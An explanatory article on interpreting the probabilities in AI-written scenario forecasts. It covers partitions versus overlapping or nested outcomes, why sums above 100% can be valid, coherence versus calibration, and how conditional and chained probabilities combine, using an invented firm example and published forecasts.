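# Reading and checking the probabilities in AI-written scenario analyses

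## What do the probabilities in an AI-written scenario analysis refer to?

An AI-written scenario analysis is a forecast in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, lists several things that might happen and gives each a probability. People ask for these forecasts when they have a decision to make, such as whether to take a job or how to price a product. The probabilities often don't come from one consistent picture of the world, although Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that users may simply trust that they do. Even when the probabilities are consistent, readers can interpret them in several ways.

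The table below is an invented example. A firm learns that a larger rival will enter its market, and its managers ask a model what is likely to happen to the firm over the next twelve months.

| Label | Statement (next twelve months) | Model's estimate (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The firm cuts its prices | 60% |
| B | The firm cuts staff | 50% |
| C | Another company acquires the firm | 20% |
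| B if A | The firm cuts staff, assuming it cuts prices | 70% |
| B if not A | The firm cuts staff, assuming it does not cut prices | 20% |

The estimates for A, B and C each cover the whole year, whatever else happens. They add up to 130%, which is fine because more than one of these things can happen. The last two rows estimate B again, each time under an assumption about A, and only the word "if" marks the change.

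A few terms from probability theory make these differences easier to state.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | A statement about the future that will turn out true or false by a stated date | The firm cuts staff within twelve months |
| Mutually exclusive | At most one of the outcomes can happen | The firm ends the year with fewer employees than today; it ends the year with more |
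| Exhaustive | At least one of the outcomes must happen | The firm ends the year with no more employees than today; it ends the year with no fewer |
| Partition | A list that is both mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one outcome happens | Fewer employees, the same number, more employees |
| Overlapping outcomes | Outcomes of which two or more can happen together | A and B |
| Nested outcomes | Outcomes in which each stricter one implies the looser ones | The firm cuts prices by at least 5%, at least 10%, at least 20% |
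| Conditional probability | The probability of one outcome on the assumption that another holds, written P(B given A) | 70% for staff cuts, assuming price cuts |
| Joint probability | The probability that two or more outcomes all happen | Price cuts and staff cuts together: 70% of 60%, or 42% |

Many of the rows that a model might write are not quite precise enough to qualify as outcomes. For example, "the firm cuts staff" leaves unclear whether one redundancy or an unfilled vacancy would count. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events and are scored for accuracy, wants its questions worded so that readers can agree, before and after the event, on what would meet the terms. Its example of a bad question is "When will the United States collapse?", and it suggests asking instead for the country's score in a named report for a named year. Without that kind of precision, nobody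 can score a 50% estimate, because nobody can say whether the event happened.

### Four kinds of list

The clearest sign of a partition is a question of the form "which one of these?". An "Other" row is also a good sign, since it suggests that somebody has considered whether the list is complete. The probabilities in a partition must sum to 100%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one of the basic constraints on related forecasts, with the pair "it happens" and "it does not happen" as the simplest case.

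Some lists only look like partitions. *Forecast Categorical and Threshold Questions*, a guide from FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts made with language models, gives an example. If the options are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the answer might be Meta, making the three probabilities sum to 100% inflates all of them. The opposite mistake is to treat "under $100" and "under $120" as mutually exclusive, although any price under $100 is also under $120. FutureSearch calls this kind of mix-up the most common error. A total of exactly 100% doesn't prove that a list is a partition, because a forecaster or software can force the total. *Metaculus introduces multiple choice questions* describes an "Auto-sum" button that makes the entries total 100%. The button is harmless on Metaculus, which reserves the format for topics where exactly one option will occur, but using it on a list like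 A, B and C would be a mistake.

Overlapping outcomes usually correspond to separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the firm will cut prices, cut staff or be bought. A reader can test for overlap by trying to imagine a single year in which two of the outcomes both happen. If that is easy, their probabilities don't have to share a single total of 100%. Each probability instead adds up to 100% with the unlisted chance that the outcome doesn't happen, so a 60% chance of price cuts implies a 40% chance of no price cuts.

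The scenarios in a list can be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility even when their probabilities come from separate yes-or-no questions. In its "question groups", Metaculus computes the community's forecast for each outcome separately and does not constrain the forecasts to sum to 100%, even if only one of the outcomes can happen. A total of 104% there is a by-product of the method and is not evidence of whether the outcomes overlap.

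Phrases such as "at least", "more than" and "above" mark nested thresholds. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an election, where a candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote has also won by at least 1%, so the wider margin cannot be more probable. The same holds for oil prices above $80, $90 and $100. The probabilities should fall or stay level as the thresholds get stricter, and their sum is not meaningful because the outcomes overlap.

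Deadlines are nested too, though this is easier to miss. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts, the median expert estimated that, if AI progress is slow, the probability of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The 1% includes the 0.08%, so someone who held both estimates would put 0.92% on the period between the two deadlines. A list worded "by 2030, by 2031, by 2032" is nested, whereas "first happens in 2030, in 2031, in 2032, later or never" is a partition.

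The words "if", "assuming", "given" or "in a world where" mark a conditional branch. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a method in which the user supplies a condition and the system forecasts the same outcome twice, once with the condition holding and once without. Metaculus has a similar format. If the condition turns out false, Metaculus annuls the forecast that assumed it and scores only the other branch. The 70% for "B if A" likewise applies only to years in which the firm cuts prices. The probability that the firm cuts prices is the 60% in the row for A.

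The probabilities for the options in a decision also don't need to add up to 100%. FutureSearch's *Forecast*, the reference page for its software, includes a forecast of whether the seller of a house near Melbourne would accept various offers. With a slow settlement, the probabilities were 48% for a lower price and 59% for a higher one. With a fast settlement, they were 55% and 66% for the same prices. The probability for making no offer was 0%. These add up to 228%, which is not an error, because each probability applies only if the buyers choose that option, and they can choose only one.

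One table can mix the types, as the invented one does with three overlapping outcomes and two conditional branches. The catastrophe survey has both conditions and deadlines. It gives 1%, 5% and 10% for the three dates if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, alongside the figures for slow progress by the same dates. Under either condition, the probabilities must not fall as the deadlines get later. Probability theory doesn't require the figures for rapid progress to be higher or lower than those for slow progress, so the gap between them reflects the experts' opinion about how much the speed of progress matters.

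### Three meanings of "scenario"

Readers can't reliably tell from the word "scenario" which type of list they have, because people use the word for at least three different things.

A scenario can mean one complete version of the future that excludes all the others. The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, built a model of the world in 2040 from 11 descriptors, each of which can take one of several states. Each scenario combines one state from every descriptor, and the 45 states give 4.05 million possible scenarios (*Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results*, 2025). For the firm, three yes-or-no outcomes give eight combinations, such as "cuts prices, keeps its staff, stays independent". Exactly one of the possible combinations must come true, so their probabilities must total 100%.

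Used more loosely, "scenario" just means an event. A model might head a paragraph "Price-war scenario (60%)" and mean only that outcome A has a 60% probability, with or without staff cuts or a takeover. In the catastrophe survey, a scenario is an assumption. The experts gave their estimates of 0.08% and 1% assuming slow and rapid progress, so those figures are not the probabilities of slow or rapid progress.

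A row reading "Price war: 60%" could mean a 60% chance that the firm cuts prices and nothing else on the list happens, that it cuts prices whatever else happens, or even that something else happens if there is a price war. Only the surrounding text can show which is meant. If it doesn't, the quickest remedy is probably to ask the model to rewrite each row as a full sentence that includes a date and states any condition.

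Many professional scenarios have no probabilities. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", for officials to test policies against. It states that the five are not mutually exclusive or meant to be exhaustive, and that estimating their likelihood is out of scope. OTexts' textbook chapter *Scenario forecasting* notes that the familiar best, middle and worst cases may each have a low probability. Scenarios like these don't divide the possible futures into separate cases that cover every outcome, so if a user asks a model to put percentages on them, a total of 100% would be an artefact.

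Experts also get this wrong. In *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a post about its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI progress scenario by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the best match to reality. Each panelist has to choose one of slow, moderate or rapid progress, however badly it fits, so the three options form a partition, and the answer is an expected share of votes. A critic pointed out in the comments that a respondent could be 51% sure or 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose the slow scenario, and would write down 30% in either case. The institute changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

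### Coherence and calibration

Once a reader knows what each number refers to, there are two separate things to ask of the set.

A set of probabilities is coherent if some single probability distribution agrees with every number in it. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives an example of incoherence in which a system assigns a probability of 0.7 to the evidence supporting a claim and 0.6 to the evidence not supporting it. No distribution allows this, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. Bruno de Finetti proved that incoherence of this kind always exposes a forecaster to a Dutch book, a set of bets at the stated probabilities that loses money whatever happens. Here, someone who pays 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is supported, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is not, has spent $1.30 to collect exactly $1. Coherence can be checked without knowing how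 things turned out, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities match what happens. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. This forecaster is coherent but very badly calibrated, since the events given a probability of 100% never happen.

Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of combined model forecasts, explains that about 70% of forecasts of 0.7 should come true. Calibration is therefore a property of many forecasts taken together. Whether the firm in the table cuts its prices does not show whether the 60% was right or wrong.

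A forecaster can be calibrated without being coherent. Suppose a model estimates the probability that each of twenty firms will cut prices and, separately, the probability that it won't. For ten of the firms the estimates are 70% and 50%, and for the other ten they are 30% and 50%. Seven firms in the first group then cut prices, and three in the second. The 70% forecasts came true seven times in ten, and the 30% forecasts three times in ten. The 50% forecasts came true for three firms in the first group and seven in the second, which is ten out of twenty. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but every pair is incoherent because it adds up to 120% or 80% instead of 100%. The errors cancel only across firms, so the calibration doesn't help a manager who needs a forecast for one of them.

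### The number as text

A language model writes text in tokens, which are roughly words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The "60%" in a scenario table is part of the text, separate from these token probabilities, and need not match them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) calls the written figure verbalized confidence and the token probabilities token confidence, and notes that studies disagree about which is better calibrated.

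A model's token probabilities can differ widely from the probabilities it states. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) told GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin. Both models answered "heads" every time, with a token probability of 0.998 or more, although both could explain the correct odds in conversation. Li and colleagues used a more forecast-like task, in which Qwen3.8-27B judged 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. The two probabilities in each pair should sum to 1. On average, they summed to about 0.74 when read off the first token of the answer, and to about 1.05 when the model wrote them out.

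This does not make the written number arbitrary. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B rates its own answers to trivia questions. Six measures built from token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in the model's stated confidence, while the network's internal activity just after the answer explained 38%. They conclude that the stated figure reflects a separate assessment of how well the answer fits the question. It is less clear whether this holds for a forecast about a firm's next twelve months, since a trivia answer is already right or wrong when the model rates it.

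Commercial services may adjust the probability again before the user sees it. FutureSearch, for example, limits its yes-or-no forecasts to between 3% and 97%, on the grounds that even near-certain outcomes are somewhat uncertain. A 3% forecast from FutureSearch can therefore mean any probability from 3% down to almost zero.

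## When can the probabilities of several outcomes properly sum to more than one?

Probabilities can properly sum to more than one, or 100%, when two or more of the outcomes can happen together. The sum is the average number of listed outcomes that will happen. In the invented table, the firm has a 60% chance of cutting prices, a 50% chance of cutting staff and a 20% chance of a takeover. These add up to 1.3, so on average 1.3 of the three will happen.

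To see why, imagine a grid with a row for each of 100 equally likely versions of the firm's next twelve months, a column for each outcome, and a tick wherever an outcome happens. Column A has 60 ticks, column B has 50 and column C has 20. That makes 130 ticks in 100 rows, or an average of 1.3 per row. The total is the same whichever rows the ticks are in. If the firm cuts staff mainly in years when it also cuts prices, for example, more rows have two ticks and more have none.

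The formal proof gives each outcome an indicator, a number that equals 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average, or expected value, of an indicator is just the probability of the outcome, since 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. The number of outcomes that happen, N, is the sum of the indicators. Averages of sums are always sums of averages, a rule that mathematicians call linearity of expectation, so:

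E[N] = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) = 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.3

MIT's *Expectation* (2010), a chapter from a mathematics course for computer scientists, has a proof that the probabilities of any collection of events add up to the average number that occur. The events don't need to be independent, so the result holds even if one makes another more or less likely. The chapter's example is a pair of dice glued together. Their average total is still 7, because each die still averages 3.5. Just as no die shows 3.5, no single year will contain 1.3 outcomes.

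The sum of several probabilities is the expected number of outcomes that will happen only if they all rest on the same assumptions about the future. The five rows of the invented table add up to 220%, but that total isn't an expected number of outcomes, because "B if A" and "B if not A" assume different versions of the year. The same is true of the 228% total for the offers on the Melbourne house.

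### What each kind of list should add up to

Probabilities must sum to 100% when exactly one of the listed outcomes will happen, because the sum equals the average number of outcomes that happen. Other lists have different limits, which depend on how many of their outcomes can happen together.

| Type of list | How many outcomes happen | Sum of the probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutually exclusive and exhaustive (a partition) | Exactly one | Exactly 100% |
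| Mutually exclusive, not exhaustive | None or one | At most 100%; the shortfall is the chance of "none of these" |
| Exhaustive, overlapping | One or more | At least 100% |
| Overlapping, not exhaustive | Any number, including none | Anything from 0% to 100% times the number of outcomes |

Forecasters encounter both exclusive and overlapping lists of outcomes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting test that includes questions about which team will win the NBA championship, where only one can win, and which people a president will meet, where the answer can be many or none.

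The table also shows why a sum above 100% is an error when the outcomes are mutually exclusive. If at most one outcome can happen, the average number of outcomes that happen can't be more than one. So a total of 130% means either that some of the outcomes can happen together or that the probabilities are incoherent.

A sum of exactly 100% does not establish that the outcomes form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them must happen. *Lecture 22* (Abel, Chapman and Demaine, 2024), a set of notes from a later version of the MIT course, describes a group of people who put their phones in a bag and each take one out at random. With ten people, each has a 10% chance of getting their own phone back. The ten probabilities sum to 100%, even though several people, or none, could get their own phones back.

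### The eight combinations

The expected number of outcomes does not determine how often they happen together. To know that, a reader needs a probability for each combination. The following probabilities for the eight combinations of A, B and C are consistent with the invented table.

| What happens in the year | Probability | Number of listed outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price cuts, staff cuts and a takeover (A, B and C) | 7% | 3 |
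| Price cuts and staff cuts only (A and B) | 35% | 2 |
| Price cuts and a takeover only (A and C) | 3% | 2 |
| Price cuts only (A) | 15% | 1 |
| Staff cuts and a takeover only (B and C) | 2% | 2 |
| Staff cuts only (B) | 6% | 1 |
| A takeover only (C) | 8% | 1 |
| None of the three | 24% | 0 |

The eight probabilities sum to 100%, as they must. Adding up the rows that contain each outcome gives back the original estimates:

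- A: 7% + 35% + 3% + 15% = 60%
- B: 7% + 35% + 2% + 6% = 50%
- C: 7% + 3% + 2% + 8% = 20%

The conditional estimates are consistent too. The firm cuts both prices and staff in 42% of cases, which is 70% of the 60% in which it cuts prices. It cuts staff but not prices in 8% of cases, which is 20% of the other 40%.

There is a 7% chance that exactly three outcomes happen, a 40% chance that exactly two do, and a 29% chance that exactly one does. The expected number of outcomes is therefore 3 × 0.07 + 2 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.29 = 0.21 + 0.80 + 0.29 = 1.3, the same as before.

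In this breakdown, there is a 24% chance that none of the outcomes will happen, even though their probabilities sum to 130%. Years with two or three outcomes more than offset the years with none, which brings the total above 100%.

### What the three numbers leave open

Other breakdowns match the estimates for A, B and C equally well. Suppose staff cuts and takeovers happen only in years when the firm also cuts its prices. The probabilities could then be 20% for all three outcomes together, 30% for price and staff cuts only, 10% for price cuts only, and 40% for none. Price cuts still total 60%, staff cuts 50% and takeovers 20%.

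The chance of "none" could also be zero, for example if the chances were 30% for both price and staff cuts but no takeover, 30% for price cuts only, 20% for staff cuts only and 20% for a takeover only. The totals for price cuts, staff cuts and a takeover are again 60%, 50% and 20%. A manager who knows only those totals can't tell whether a year with none of these events is impossible or has a 40% chance.

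Abel and colleagues compare two ways of shuffling a group's phones. In one, everyone puts their phone in a bag and draws one at random. In the other, everyone puts their phone on the rotating centre of a restaurant table, someone spins it, and it stops with a phone in front of each person. With the table, either everyone gets their own phone back or nobody does. With ten people, each person has a 10% chance of getting their own phone back either way, so the expected number who do is one. However, the chance that nobody does is 90% with the table and about 37% with the bag.

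Individual probabilities limit the chance that at least one outcome happens. This chance can't be lower than the largest single probability. For the firm, that is the 60% chance of price cuts, since every year with price cuts is a year with at least one of the outcomes. The upper limit is the sum of the probabilities or 100%, whichever is smaller. In the grid, each row with at least one tick contains a different tick, so there can't be more such rows than ticks. Here there are 130 ticks but only 100 rows, so the upper limit is 100%.

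The chance that the firm cuts both prices and staff is between 10% and 50%. It can't be more than 50%, because staff cuts happen in only 50 of the 100 rows. It can't be less than 10%, because price cuts happen in 60 rows, which leaves only 40 that could have staff cuts alone. At least ten of the 50 rows with staff cuts must therefore also have price cuts.

In symbols, the limits are:

- max(P(A), P(B), P(C)) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B) + P(C))
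- max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

George Boole's work on logic in the 1850s implied these limits. Fréchet (1935) derived them explicitly in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales*, and mathematicians now call them the Fréchet inequalities.

More information narrows the range. The invented table also gives a 70% chance of staff cuts if the firm cuts prices, so the chance of both is 42%. The chance of price cuts, staff cuts or both is then 60% + 50% − 42% = 68%. Takeovers might happen only alongside at least one of these cuts, or only without either, so the chance of at least one of the three outcomes is between 68% and 88%. The chance of none is therefore between 12% and 32%, rather than between 0% and 40%.

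The three probabilities provide no evidence that the outcomes are independent, so multiplying to find the chance that none of them happens requires an extra assumption about the world. For the firm, multiplying would give 40% × 50% × 80%, or 16%. But a firm under pressure from a rival probably cuts prices and staff in the same years, and the table's 70% and 20% reflect this.

FutureSearch's *SpaceX IPO Price and Stock Forecast to 2027* (2026), a real AI forecast, has the same structure. It covers four milestones behind an optimistic valuation of the rocket company. In June 2026, the probabilities were 94% for 15 million subscribers to its satellite internet service, 74% for an operational orbital mission by its Starship rocket, 40% for $10 billion of AI revenue, and 8% for positive free cash flow (bringing in more cash than it spends). These add up to 216%, so the forecast was that about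 two of the four would happen. By mid-November, SpaceX had reached two of them, the AI revenue and the Starship mission.

The June figures alone are consistent with any chance from 0% to 8% that all four milestones happen. Multiplying the figures gives about 2%, but FutureSearch argues that the spending needed for the AI and Starship milestones prevents positive cash flow. If so, the milestones are not independent and 2% is probably too high. FutureSearch made a separate forecast of how the milestones would combine, which is the right approach when a decision depends on several things happening together.

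### Why dividing by the total is wrong

Someone who thinks every list must add up to 100% may wrongly divide each probability in the invented table by 1.3. This lowers the probability of price cuts from 60% to 46%, of staff cuts from 50% to 38% and of a takeover from 20% to 15%. The new numbers add up to 100%, apart from rounding, but they are no longer the probabilities of these outcomes.

The 46% is the share of the expected events that are price cuts. If 100 similar firms went through the same year, they would have 130 of the listed events between them, and 60 of those would be price cuts. A manager deciding whether to prepare for price cuts needs the chance that the firm cuts its prices, which is still 60%. The 46% is also not the chance that the firm cuts prices and does nothing else on the list, which is 15% in the breakdown above.

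Dividing by the total also makes each probability depend on which other outcomes are listed. Suppose the managers add a fourth outcome, that the firm replaces its chief executive, and the model gives it 30%. The total rises to 160%, and the rescaled chance of price cuts drops from 46% to 37.5%, although neither the market nor anyone's information about prices has changed.

The more the outcomes overlap, the more dividing their probabilities by the total distorts them. Dividing the June figures for SpaceX by 2.16 would cut the most likely milestone from 94% to 44%, making it look less likely than not.

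Rescaling probabilities to add up to 100% can be appropriate in a partition, where exactly one of the listed outcomes will occur. If the options in a multiple-choice question on Metaculus add up to 98.5%, the Auto-sum button distributes the missing 1.5% in proportion to the probabilities already entered, so an option at 60% rises to about 60.9%. The missing 1.5% must belong somewhere in the list because no other outcome is possible. A partition that adds up to more than 100% also needs a correction, though rescaling isn't always the best one.

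### Thresholds have no required total

On 10 June 2026, FutureSearch (2026) estimated a 95% chance that Brent crude oil would close above $74.99 a barrel on 30 June, a 93% chance that it would close above $76.99, and a 52% chance that it would close above $92.99. The probabilities fall as the price threshold rises, as they should, and add up to 240%.

The 240% is the expected number of thresholds the price will clear, 2.4 out of three. This interpretation is correct but rarely useful, because the total depends on which thresholds somebody chose. Adding a threshold of $70 would raise the total to at least 335% even if the outlook for oil stayed the same.

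The differences between neighbouring thresholds are more useful, since they turn the nested list into a partition:

| Closing price on 30 June | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $74.99 or less | 100% − 95% | 5% |
| Above $74.99, up to $76.99 | 95% − 93% | 2% |
| Above $76.99, up to $92.99 | 93% − 52% | 41% |
| Above $92.99 | 52% | 52% |

These four must sum to 100%, and they do. A negative difference would be a sign of incoherence.

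The total of a nested list is useful when the quantity is a whole number and the list includes every step, "at least one", "at least two" and so on, because the probabilities then add up to the quantity's expected value. MIT proves this by counting how many times each result contributes. A result of three, for example, contributes three times because it is included in "at least one", "at least two" and "at least three". In the breakdown for the firm, the chance of at least one outcome is 76%, of at least two 47%, and of all three 7%, which again adds up to 130%.

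These totals can be very large. MIT's example is a computer program with a 1% chance of crashing at the end of each hour if it has not crashed already. The chance that it is still running is 100% after zero hours, 99% after one hour, about 98% after two hours, and so on. The whole series adds up to 10,000%, or 100, which is the average number of hours the program runs before it crashes.

The same rule can be used to check whether two sets of forecasts agree. In mid-November, FutureSearch put the chance that at least one of the four SpaceX milestones would happen at 100%, at least two at 98%, at least three at 78%, and all four at 10%. These add up to 286%, or an expected 2.86 milestones. The forecasts for each milestone should add up to the same total. AI revenue counted as 100% because that milestone had already happened. FutureSearch put the subscriber target at 87% and cash flow at 11%.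 The totals match if Starship was at 88%, but its last published figure was 80%. FutureSearch may have raised that estimate after the 13 November Starship flight. Otherwise, the forecasts were slightly inconsistent.

### When a forced total hides a missing option

The opposite mistake, making the probabilities in an incomplete list sum to 100%, inflates every one of them. FutureSearch's *Forecast Categorical Outcomes for Two Stealth Labs* gives figures that show the size of the effect. One question was which field would produce the first major result by the end of 2028 from Ineffable Intelligence, an AI company that had released nothing to the public.

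The middle column below shows the actual forecast. The last column shows the result of deleting the two catch-all options and rescaling the rest to 100%.

| Option | Full list | Catch-all options removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games or simulated environments | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics or theory | 18% | 27% |
| Software or computer agents | 10% | 15% |
| Robotics or physical world | 5% | 8% |
| Other domain | 11% | – |
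| No public result by 2028 | 23% | – |

The four named fields have a total probability of 66%. Since they are mutually exclusive, the remaining 34% is the chance that none of them is right. Removing the catch-all options raises the probability of games from 33% to 50%. The 50% is correct only if we assume that the result comes by the deadline and in one of the four named fields. A reader who doesn't know about the missing options will take it as the overall chance.

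A sum of 130% makes people check the list again, but a list with a missing option can still add up to 100%. FutureSearch suggests trying to imagine a headline that none of the options would cover. If you can, the list needs an "Other" option. When a list has a deadline, it is also easy to forget "nothing happens by then", which was the second most likely option for Ineffable Intelligence.

### How forecasting services handle the total

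FutureSearch's software has separate question types for partitions and nested outcomes. Partitions use "categorical" questions, whose probabilities sum to exactly 100%. Nested outcomes use "thresholded" questions, where the user enters the outcomes from least to most strict and the probabilities have no required total.

In both types, the software researches all the options together. FutureSearch warns that if a user requests a separate yes-or-no forecast for each option, the probabilities won't add up to one, because no run takes the others into account. This is a defect when the options are mutually exclusive. Overlapping outcomes, such as the SpaceX milestones, fit neither type, and separate yes-or-no forecasts are appropriate for them.

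Metaculus also ties the 100% rule to the type of question. Probabilities on a multiple-choice question must sum to 100% because Metaculus scores the forecast only on the option that turns out to be right. Without a fixed total, a forecaster could put 99% on every option and always score well. A question group needs no fixed total because Metaculus scores each outcome as a separate yes-or-no question, so a high probability on something that doesn't happen lowers the score.

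Chatbots usually answer in ordinary text, without a question type to show which rule applies, so the reader has to work it out from the outcomes.

### How to read a sum above 100%

1. Leave out any row that assumes something the other rows don't, such as "if the firm cuts prices" or "if we offer more". Add up only probabilities that describe the same future over the same period.
2. Look for two rows that could both come true. If there are none, the list is mutually exclusive and a total above 100% is an error, apart from a point or two of rounding.
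3. If the rows are steps on one scale, such as prices or deadlines, ignore the total. Check that the probabilities never rise as the steps get stricter, and subtract neighbouring steps to get the chance of each range.
4. If the rows are different events that can happen together, keep the probabilities as they are and read the total as an expected number. Then consider whether that number is believable. Ten possible crises at 40% each may all look reasonable one by one, but together they predict four crises in the period.
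5. If the decision depends on "none of these" or "both of these", work out the limits from the individual probabilities. When the range is too wide to be useful, ask the model for the probability of each combination.

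## How are conditional probabilities read, and do models' conditionals fit their overall estimates?

In the invented table, the firm has a 70% chance of cutting staff if it cuts prices and a 20% chance if it doesn't. These two percentages add up to 90%, but they don't have to add up to anything in particular. In the grid of 100 versions of the firm's year, they are shares of different rows: the 60 with price cuts and the 40 without. Both could be 5%, or both could be 95%. Conditional probabilities must total 100% only when they cover every outcome of a partition under the same assumption. Suppose, for example, that the model divides staff cuts by size:

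| Assumption | No staff cuts | Cuts of up to 10% | Larger cuts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The firm cuts prices | 30% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| The firm does not cut prices | 80% | 15% | 5% | 100% |

Each row must add up to 100%. The columns have no required total, and the first one adds up to 110% without any error.

A conditional probability also depends on which event is assumed. In the earlier breakdown into eight combinations, price cuts and a takeover happen together in 10 of the 100 rows. Price cuts happen in 60 rows, so the chance of a takeover if the firm cuts prices is 10 out of 60, or about 17%. A takeover happens in 20 rows, so the chance of price cuts if there is a takeover is 10 out of 20, or 50%. A heading such as "Takeover linked to price cuts: 50%" could refer to either probability, and a reader who picks the wrong one will be wrong by a factor of three.

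### From the branches to the overall estimate

The overall probability of an outcome is the average of its conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each condition. Mathematicians call this the law of total probability. For staff cuts:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

P(B) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50

The invented table has 50% for staff cuts, so its estimates fit together.

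The overall chance of staff cuts is an average of the chances in the two branches, so it must lie between 20% and 70%, whatever the chance of price cuts. If a model gave 75%, a reader could see right away that its estimates were inconsistent.

An overall figure inside the range can still be inconsistent. Rearranging the formula gives the probability of the condition that the other three numbers imply:

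P(A) = (P(B) − P(B given not A)) / (P(B given A) − P(B given not A))

If the model had put staff cuts at 30%, the implied probability of price cuts would be (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2), or 20%, which contradicts the 60% in the row for price cuts. The same rearrangement helps when a model has left out the probability of the condition, since the reader can then judge whether the implied probability is believable.

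The law also requires that the changes news could make to a forecast cancel out on average. Learning that the firm has cut its prices would raise the chance of staff cuts by 20 points, from 50% to 70%. Learning that it won't would lower the chance by 30 points, to 20%. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall are both 12 points (0.6 × 20 and 0.4 × 30). A very unlikely condition barely affects the overall figure, even if meeting it would change the forecast a lot.

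McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this to choose questions in *Conditional Trees*. They asked eight skilled forecasters how various events would change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They then ranked the events by the change a forecaster should expect from learning whether each one happened, which depends on both the size of the change and the chance of the event. An event that would greatly change a forecaster's estimate but almost certainly won't happen scores close to zero.

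FutureSearch forecasts the two branches of a conditional question together to keep them consistent. The output has a column for each branch instead of the usual overall forecast, so a user who wants an overall figure also needs a probability for the condition. If the two branch forecasts are nearly the same, the condition makes little difference to the outcome, and the overall forecast will be close to both.

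### Chains of conditions

Scenario analyses often tell a story in steps. The firm cuts its prices, the lost revenue leads it to cut staff, and a competitor then buys the weakened company. The chain rule gives the probability of the whole story:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In the eight-way breakdown, price cuts and staff cuts happen together in 42% of years, and all three events, including a takeover, happen in 7% of years. The chance of a takeover given both kinds of cut is therefore 7/42, or about 17%, and the product 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.17 is about 7%.

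Every factor after the first has to be the probability of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. A common slip would be to use the overall estimates instead. Multiplying 60% by the overall 50% gives a 30% chance of both price and staff cuts, rather than the correct 42%. The error grows with the length of the chain. If each of five steps has a 50% chance overall, but a 90% chance once the previous ones have happened, the correct product is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 33%. Multiplying the overall figures gives about 3%.

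The slip makes a story look too likely, rather than too unlikely, when the early steps make the later ones harder. In the SpaceX milestones, for example, spending on AI and Starship reduces the chance of positive cash flow.

Another mistake is to treat the probability of the story as the probability of its ending. The chain above has a 7% chance, but the chance of a takeover is 20%. The other 13 points come from years in which a takeover follows price cuts alone (3%), staff cuts alone (2%) or neither (8%). A model that describes only this chain and multiplies the probabilities along it has estimated less than half of the risk. To estimate the full risk, it has to add the probabilities of all the routes, which again applies the law of total probability.

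### Scenarios need weights

Central banks have used scenarios for about thirty years, mostly without probabilities. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at the US Federal Reserve prepare a main forecast and several alternatives before each interest-rate meeting. Each is a conditional forecast, which describes what would happen to growth and prices under certain assumptions, such as a credit squeeze, but not how likely those assumptions are. In April 2025 the Bank of Canada replaced its main forecast with two scenarios and assigned no probabilities to them. Commercial forecasting firms often add probability weights because their clients want a single figure.

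Without a probability for each scenario, a set of scenarios can only give a range for the overall estimate. Someone who knew the chance of staff cuts with and without a price cut, but not the chance of a price cut, could say only that the overall chance of staff cuts was between 20% and 70%. Similarly, the survey on AI-related catastrophes gives separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress, but a reader would need a probability for every speed of progress to combine them into one overall estimate. The expert panel's 23% for "rapid" can't be used as one of those probabilities, because it is an expected share of votes.

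Adrian and colleagues show that the weights are probabilities only if the assumptions behind the scenarios form a partition, and the scenarios and the overall forecast all come from the same model of the economy. In a partition, exactly one of the assumptions must hold. Under these conditions, the weighted average is the law of total probability with more than two branches. Real sets of scenarios rarely meet them. The Federal Reserve's set for December 2007 had one scenario with stronger domestic demand and another with stronger domestic demand and better exports, so the two overlapped.

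For sets like this, Adrian and colleagues propose a different way to find weights. They start with a separate forecast of the whole range of possible growth rates, then use a computer to find the mixture of scenarios that matches it most closely. They applied this method to the scenarios from December 2007, when the US entered recession. One was a "Credit Crunch", in which the economy would shrink slightly over the following year.

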